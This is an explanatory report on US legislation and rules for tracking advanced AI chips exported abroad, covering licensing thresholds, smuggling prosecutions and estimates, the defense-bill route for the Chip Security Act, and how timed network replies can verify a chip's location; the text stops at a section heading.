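# US legislation to track advanced AI chips and enforce export controls on them

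## How chip export controls are enforced and how Congress changes them

The United States restricts exports of the chips that train and run the most capable AI systems, chiefly to keep them out of China. Commerce Department officials decide which chips need a licence and which buyers may have them. They know much less about where a chip is once it has left the country, because it can pass through several companies before anyone uses it, and usually nobody has to tell the government where it ended up. Since 2025, members of Congress have introduced several bills to address this. The best known, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to verify where their exported chips are. It had not become law by 8 December 2026, when House and Senate leaders released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill.

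### What the controls cover, and why

An advanced AI chip is a data center processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once and moves data to and from memory very fast. Companies link thousands of these chips to train a large model. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Two Nvidia chip families are relevant here. Hopper includes the H200 and the H20, a weaker version for China. Blackwell is newer and faster than Hopper.

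Export rules describe such chips mainly by performance. The central measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers therefore gets the same score either way. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

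The stated reason for the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with civilian and military uses. In its newest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS argues that a rival with enough computing power could train AI models to help develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. (The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.) The controls are also meant to keep an edge over China in the race for AI predominance, according to Tang's (2026) Associated Press report, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

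### From October 2022 to the H200 licences

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it administers. It revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the US limits, but the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

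In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader scheme that would have set up a tiered licensing system for the whole world. In May, under new leadership, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

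The largest loosening came after President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let China buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, which meant it refused them unless the applicant could justify an exception. It now decides case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if American customers could already buy it when the rule was published.

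Under the terms, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that American customers have received. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users, and the applicant must give BIS a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other jurisdictions. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil. The Taiwanese-made H200 therefore passes through the United States on its way to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff when the chip enters the United States. JD Supra, a legal news service, describes the tariff as a fee the government collects in exchange for allowing the sales.

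Most of these conditions apply before the chip leaves the country. They also mean, oddly, that a Chinese company seeking H200s gets case-by-case review if the data center is in Shanghai but still faces a presumption of denial if it is in Kuala Lumpur.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the change in a statement, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. On 14 July 2026 he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports of the H200 had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But the US approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to the headline of Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China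 in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips remain off limits to China, though Trump has suggested that sales might be possible in two to three years (Seyfferth, 2026, *Trump stellt Blackwell-Verkauf an China in Aussicht*). *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes officials' concern that Chinese firms may have already bought the chips through overseas subsidiaries, and new guidance meant to stop such purchases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration sees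 no need to tighten controls on older chips further (ABC News, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

### How the rules apply to a sale

An exporter first identifies the item's Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. A few related numbers ending in ".z" cover servers that would otherwise be classified in another category, such as encryption equipment. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, applies to chips under 3A090 and 4A090, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

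Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on several things at once:

- **The destination.** China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong. Chips for any of these countries, or for Macau, need a licence. Since 19 November 2026 so do chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not allow. Companies with American parents are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale.
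- **The buyer's ownership.** A company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China needs a licence wherever in the world it takes delivery.
- **The buyer's name.** BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that face licence requirements of their own. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and required foundries to get a licence before sending them chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records.
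- **The use.** Since November 2026 an exporter also needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere, that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H200s.

The limit on data centers deals with remote access, the use of a chip in another country over the internet. Those barred from buying chips had been able to rent them lawfully, and checking a chip's location would not reveal this because the chip remains at its declared location.

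Much in this system depends on what a seller "knows". Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can know it without having seen proof. BIS guidance lists "red flags" that oblige sellers to ask questions, and it forbids them to "self-blind" by avoiding information. Even so, as Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia and the companies that build servers with its chips are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller passes the goods on, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert them. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that has published several proposals for enforcing chip controls.

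The reseller is liable. The law applies to foreign companies and individuals as much as to American ones, a principle American officials express as "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose civil penalties by itself, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to secure an indictment and, for a defendant abroad, an extradition. Liability therefore falls most heavily on the companies that American investigators find hardest to reach. The chipmaker has no general duty to look for its own chips, although it has the best technical means of recognizing them.

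### One server on its way to a data center

Suppose Nvidia sells a batch of GPUs to a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell, which mounts them in servers. Some large customers buy directly from the builder or from Nvidia, while others buy through distributors and resellers. In this example, the builder sells the servers to a distributor. There are few major distributors, and Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer, so this one sells the servers to a reseller, one of the smaller firms scattered around the world. The reseller then sells them to a data center in Malaysia.

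Officials have quite good information about the start of this journey. Before the servers leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files details in the government's Automated Export System, including the type of goods, the quantity and the recipient. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read the filing. If the sale needs a licence, BIS also has the application, which lists the quantity and the end user. A server that a contractor assembles in Asia and ships from there has no filing in the export system, although the EAR still apply to it.

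The government can track chips only as far as the recipient named on the form. If the reseller in Malaysia moves the servers to another buyer in the same country, or sends them on to China, the reseller may well need a licence, but BIS will learn of the transfer only if the reseller applies for one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the government's records show how much has gone to a customer over time, but not what is in the building today. Companies must keep records of their transactions for BIS to inspect, but the regulations do not require them to log the chips on their racks. The exception is a small class of data centers with advance approval from BIS, which must keep such logs and report twice a year.

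Officials could in principle follow the paperwork further, from invoice to bill of lading to warehouse receipt. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as one of the weakest methods, because smugglers forge documents and hide behind shell companies, and because inspecting a foreign firm's records may require a foreign government's cooperation. They consider it useful mainly for confirming that American companies are not themselves selling to prohibited customers. A tracking mandate is aimed at what happens to the chips after those companies sell them.

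### How a chip bill becomes law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes it to keep a list of controlled goods, require licences and prohibit unauthorized transfers. The act also lets BIS change its rules without first publishing a proposal and inviting comment, which explains how policy on a single chip could reverse within three months. Other parts of the executive branch sometimes write the rules. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text of the November 2026 rule, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An administration could quickly order location checks by the same route, and a later one could drop them just as quickly, whereas a statute would bind both.

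Passing a new export control law is slow. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs oversee export controls, so a chip bill normally goes to those two committees. To save time, sponsors often introduce companion bills with matching texts so that both committees can start work at the same time. Both chambers must still pass identical text.

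Each committee's chair sets its agenda and can block a bill by leaving it off the schedule. House members can force a bill out of committee with 218 signatures, but they seldom succeed. On the Senate floor, most minor bills pass by unanimous consent, so a single senator can stop one by telling the party leader that he or she will object, a practice known as a hold. The leader can override the objection, but this takes 60 votes and several days of floor time, so leaders rarely do it for a narrow export bill. A bill that passes one chamber may still not become law. Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access had passed the House but was not yet law when Tang described it in mid-November 2026.

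The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy, is therefore an appealing place to put such measures. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. In six of the fiscal years since 1977, a president vetoed a defense bill, but one still became law. A measure in the NDAA does not need separate floor time, and a senator who wants to block the measure has to hold up the defense bill. The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019.

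The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes its own version of the NDAA. The House committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, and the Senate committee approved its version by 18 to 9 on 10 June, after meeting mostly in private (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Sponsors can add a chip measure in committee or through a floor amendment. In the House, the Rules Committee chooses which amendments members may offer. It selected 312 for the fiscal 2027 bill, in a resolution that would also have attached a voter-eligibility measure. The House rejected the resolution on 30 June, 198 to 224, which delayed a bill that Congress has always passed.

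The House and Senate must then reconcile their two versions. Sometimes they appoint a formal conference committee. In recent years, the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services Committees have more often negotiated a text in private, with party leaders settling any remaining disputes. When a provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, the negotiators customarily ask that committee's leaders whether they accept it. This gives the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who could have blocked a chip bill by not scheduling it, a second chance to stop it. Both chambers then vote on the negotiated text as a whole, with little or no opportunity to amend it, so negotiators can drop a provision that one chamber has passed without a recorded vote against it.

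The fiscal 2027 defense bill was already later than average when its negotiated text appeared. Since fiscal 1977, the annual defense bill has become law on average 45 days into the fiscal year, in mid-November. Bills that have not passed expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

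## How restricted chips reach China, and how many

The argument for tracking chips depends on how many reach China illegally, and how they get there. Most of the evidence comes from criminal cases and reporters' interviews with sellers, and published estimates of the total draw on both. No court has yet tried the largest allegations.

### The usual routes

A smuggler needs a buyer outside China whom a server builder or reseller will accept. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two ways to set one up. The simpler way is to register a shell company in a third country, buy modest numbers of chips from resellers there and send them on to China. The more ambitious way is to set up a working cloud company, which can place much larger orders directly with server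 builders or Nvidia and then re-export some of the chips.

Hiding the goods in transit seems to take little skill. Sellers told reporters they had relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Southeast Asia is repeatedly named as the place where records of the shipments end. In early 2025, for instance, Singapore's authorities arrested three people they suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

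The trade is fairly open inside China because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips under US export controls. CNAS found 132 listings for such chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, collects similar counts from the press. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

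Smuggling chips is profitable. One broker handled an order of about 2,000 chips that sold for $103 million, when the chips were worth roughly $50 million at manufacturers' prices. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three deals described in the press. By comparison, BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls.

### The Super Micro indictment

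On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men connected with Super Micro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme.

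Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as though for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. According to prosecutors, the men and Company-1's executives also forged records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve the orders.

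Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all of its purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. If that is right, the smuggled servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, the range Epoch AI uses in its own estimate.

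Prosecutors say the defendants tried to pass inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. They first used the replicas for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, then reused some when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing for the Commerce visit by using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the staging to December 2025 and reports an allegation that Sun also lied to the Commerce officer.

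Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The plea establishes only Sun's guilt. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges, and Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that the trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

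On 8 December 2026, the day the negotiated defense bill came out, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also at large. Shao allegedly ordered servers through his own companies to hide that the servers were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

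According to the new charges, as summarized in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), the server maker's compliance department put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and said in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

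### Operation Gatekeeper and other prosecutions

Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Texas, involved less money than the Super Micro case but has produced firmer results. The Justice Department announced it in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. By then Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H200 and H100 chips. (The H100 is an earlier Hopper chip, as fast as the H200 but with less memory.) They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

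The $160 million includes failed attempts to export chips. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China. Federal agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the investigation. Some of the chips Hsu dealt in were H200s, and BIS began considering licences to sell that model to China a month after the announcement.

Two other men were charged but had not yet answered the charges in court when the department announced the case. One of them, Fanyue Gong, owns a technology company in New York. According to the complaint, his associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for somebody else. The purchasers claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at several American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with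 ones naming an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers then described the goods as generic computer parts.

Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm, and agreed to have them keep quiet about the destination. After the authorities detained one shipment, he allegedly helped devise a story to get it released. Both men were in custody in December 2025.

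Prosecutors have brought further cases since then. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and third countries to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government itself. In most cases, the known customers are companies and brokers.

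On 25 March 2026, the Justice Department also announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national over a plot to send restricted chips to China. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the bill, gives the total as 600 chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 per chip, which looks too high. A $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, cited by CNAS, comes to $50,000 per chip with the servers included. The 600 may be servers, which commonly hold eight chips each.

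### Estimates of the total

Smuggled chip sales go unreported, so all figures for the total come from models. CNAS (2023) expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. Its 2025 report estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The 2025 estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald took the two routes described above, the shell company and the cloud company, and set a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of cloud fronts and the size of their orders. The model draws a random value from each range, computes a total, and repeats this many times. The median total is 140,000. The stock that sellers claimed to hold in online listings implied a similar number, about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though Fist and Grunewald call these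 data patchy and probably unreliable.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended the CNAS figure to cover 2025. Epoch AI then published the most detailed estimate in April 2026, measured in H100 equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed on 8-bit numbers. A B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, so a switch to Blackwell chips like the B200 raises the total even if the number of chips stays the same.

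Epoch AI estimates the total twice. The first estimate starts from 12 alleged cases of diversion in 2024 and 2025, ranging from a college student with six chips to Super Micro with about 80,000. Epoch AI discounts these for false or exaggerated claims, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators and reporters find 25% of smuggled chips, so each chip found represents four smuggled. At 10%, each would represent ten, and at 80%, 1.25. The 25% figure is an educated guess based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

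The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an estimate for chips that buyers get without going through these sellers. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, near the geometric mean of each range, would sell 120,000 chips that year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which brings the total to roughly 146,000. The full simulation of this method gives 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 for the calculation based on alleged cases. Epoch AI combines the two into an estimate with a median of about 660,000.

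The table gives the medians as Epoch AI compiled them, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

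The three estimates share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS model, and Epoch AI used parts of it for the market calculation, including the assumed sales per seller. An error in that assumption would affect all three estimates.

The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's entry for Megaspeed is the difference, about 50,000 chips, which it treats as possibly smuggled. Its model allows for the chance that none of them were.

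Still, the low end of these ranges looks doubtful if prosecutors can prove their case. The Super Micro servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 were worth $510 million, which is about 16,000 chips at Epoch AI's average price for those servers. That is nearly as many as the 17,000 at the bottom of the CNAS range for all of 2024.

CNAS estimated that smuggling supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For inference, which means running finished models, the median was 6%. To get these figures, CNAS compared smuggled chips with legal imports of the H20 and with Huawei's Ascend chips, some of which TSMC had made.

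Epoch AI's figures are higher. The alleged smuggling cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or produced itself, which implies a lawful total of around 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents would be about a third of China's total computing power, and the top of its range would be more than half. The median is three times the computing power of all the H20s that China imported, for almost $18 billion, before the April 2025 ban.

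All these figures stop at the end of 2025, and the market has changed since. Epoch AI thinks that the H20 ban drove part of that year's increase in smuggling, and that the breakup of several large operations may have reduced the flow. Licensed sales could now far exceed smuggling if Beijing allowed them. US officials approved nearly 900,000 chips for China in six months, almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled over two years. But smugglers also offer Blackwell chips, which no licence currently covers and which Epoch AI estimates made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

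### What Nvidia has said about diversion

Nvidia long played down the problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and will not fit in a backpack. The weight is a poor argument against smuggling, because Company-1's servers allegedly travelled by ordinary freight and the smugglers' difficulty was with paperwork.

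A month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, according to Inquisitr. Patel notes that the company has repeatedly said it complies with the rules and cannot see what happens to its products after they leave authorized channels. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because Nvidia cannot vouch for its chips if it doesn't know where they go.

Nvidia does see some of what happens to its chips after they are sold. It catalogued the chips at Megaspeed's sites. According to a report that Epoch AI quotes, when a broker arranged the $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. It is unclear whether they knew who the customer was.

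By December 2026 Huang had narrowed his claim, telling lawmakers only that Nvidia had not developed evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. He promised to find out whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so, conceding that the question is open but not that diversion is large.

### Which cases a location check would have caught

A rule could require every exported chip to prove, within some weeks of delivery, that it is at its declared site. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that such a check reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be switched on and connected to a network to respond. Smugglers would presumably keep their chips offline, so the usual warning would be a missing reply from a chip declared to be in Malaysia, say, and only rarely a signal from China.

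The Super Micro allegations are the best argument for such a check. A replica with a genuine serial-number sticker may fool an inspector, but it has no working chip to respond. Company-1 kept buying for two years, so missing responses from its first large deliveries could have stopped later ones, though the check would have come too late for the first batches. Company-1 could also have delayed action by claiming that the servers were still in storage, which is roughly what the dummy servers were meant to show. The check's success would therefore depend on a firm deadline and on someone halting sales once it passed.

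A check would also have largely settled whether Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips were in China or had only moved to another approved data center, because chips in China could not have passed as being in an approved one. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would still pass, as would the servers ordered through the Japanese company, as long as they stayed where that company had said they would be. The check would not reveal Shao's part in the purchase.

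The smuggling in the Gatekeeper case would have been much harder to catch. Some of the straw purchasers allegedly claimed to be buying for American customers, so the sellers had no reason to expect an export. The chips then left the country as generic computer parts, so a duty that begins when an exporter declares an advanced chip would never have applied. To catch them, the rule would also have to cover chips sold inside the United States, or smuggled chips would have to be detectable when they went online in China. But a missing reply would have stood out for the chips that purchasers claimed were for third countries.

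Lui's case could fall on either side, depending on whether the original sellers thought the servers were staying in California.

A check could detect most of the smuggling alleged so far, measured by volume, because the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for most of the chips. That might change, because smugglers who knew that exported chips would be checked would have good reason to buy them inside the United States, as Gong's associates allegedly did.

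## 2024 to 2026: methods for checking where a chip is

A remote location check has to establish which chip is responding and roughly how far away it is. Recent AI chips already have the security features needed for this, and the check also requires some software and a network of ordinary servers. Researchers described the method in 2024, and by May 2026 Nvidia was offering customers free, optional software that reports where their chips are.

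### The 2024 proposals

Location checks grew out of a broader idea of building controls into AI chips themselves. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, discussed several such controls. One was an operating licence, a digital permit that a chip would need to keep working normally. Another was location verification, meaning any method of confirming that an exported chip is where it is supposed to be.

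Brass and Aarne worked out the second idea in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They proposed software that would let a chip's owner support a claim about the chip's approximate location without letting anyone else monitor the chip at will. They thought regulators might later want chips that stop working in the wrong country, as some printer cartridges do, but the location check does not depend on this feature. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists such location-based restrictions, or "geofencing", among the ways to track chips, although a geofence still needs a separate method of locating the chip.

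Locating a chip that could be anywhere in the world is hard, but confirming that it is outside China is much easier, because an error of several hundred kilometres often makes no difference. Export enforcement mostly needs this confirmation, and IAPS recommended adding the ability to provide it to chips as soon as possible.

GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but a receiver reports a position it calculates from satellite signals, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. IAPS cites one team that built a working attack for about $200, and another at the University of Texas that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Satellite signals also may not reach AI chips, which sit in metal racks inside large buildings.

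Phones can find their position from nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks, usually to within 50 to 500 metres in a city. A chip would probably need an added antenna to do the same, and one researcher faked such a position for less than $120. An internet address also gives a rough location, but anyone can change the address with a virtual private network.

IAPS preferred timing the chip's replies to servers at known locations. This is the least precise of these methods, with errors of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but a cheat would have to send a signal faster than the network, and ultimately the speed of light, allows.

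Brass and Aarne thought the method would deter companies that are anxious to stay within the law, and probably also companies that would pay to cheat but want to avoid discovery. A government that does not care about getting caught could still find ways around it, at some cost. They compared the check to an email spam filter, which is useful even though skilled spammers get through.

### How a timed reply limits the distance

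Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based, depends on attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key built into it. Without attestation, a smuggler could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Attestation would force that computer to forward each message to Shenzhen for the chip to sign, which would add a detectable delay.

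The trusted computers that do the timing are landmark servers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe an exchange that runs roughly as follows:

1. A landmark server opens an encrypted connection to the chip, sends it a challenge and notes the time. The challenge should be a new random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance and store it closer to the server.
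2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, which no other chip has, and sends back the result.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature. A wrong signature means that something other than the expected chip has answered.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.
5. Other landmark servers do the same, and the verifier combines their results.

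The distance calculation in step 4 is short:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. (IAPS starts from the one-way time, so its version has no division.) Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance.

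Suppose a chip whose owner says it is in Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore in 6 milliseconds. If the verifier assumes that processing took no time, the chip can be at most 600 kilometres from the server. Hong Kong and Shenzhen, in southern China, are about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in either city.

Assuming zero processing time is the cautious choice. If the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign the challenge, the true limit is 500 kilometres, and the verifier's limit is merely too high. Overestimating the processing time is worse. A verifier who subtracts 3 milliseconds when the chip needs only 1 will calculate a limit of 300 kilometres for a chip that could be 500 kilometres away.

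Fibre is not the fastest possible route. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so a determined smuggler might beat the fibre limit. To be safe against this, the verifier can use the speed of light in a vacuum. The 6-millisecond reply then puts the chip within 900 kilometres of Singapore, which still rules out southern China. Slower replies can give different answers at the two speeds:

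| Round trip to Singapore | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Is Hong Kong (2,600 km) ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | Yes, at both speeds |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Yes, at both speeds |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | At fibre speed only |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The cut-off for ruling out Hong Kong is 26 milliseconds at fibre speed and about 17 at vacuum speed. The reply would have to arrive within about 20 milliseconds at fibre speed, or 13 at vacuum speed, to also rule out Hainan, an island province roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

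More chips in lawful places will fail the stricter standard. Brass and Aarne tried the calculation on real network timings and thought that lawfully located chips might fail in more than half of cases. The failure rate depends heavily on how close the servers are to the chips.

IAPS also worries about dark fibre, which is spare cable that a company can lease for its own traffic. A private line avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet, so it can make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier estimates the chip's likely distance from typical internet speeds. If ordinary traffic covers only 50 kilometres per millisecond of round trip, for example, a chip in Hong Kong with a perfect private line to Singapore would answer in 26 milliseconds and seem to be 1,300 kilometres away. A private line cannot cause this error with the formula above, which already assumes that the signal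 travels in a straight line at the full speed of light in fibre.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

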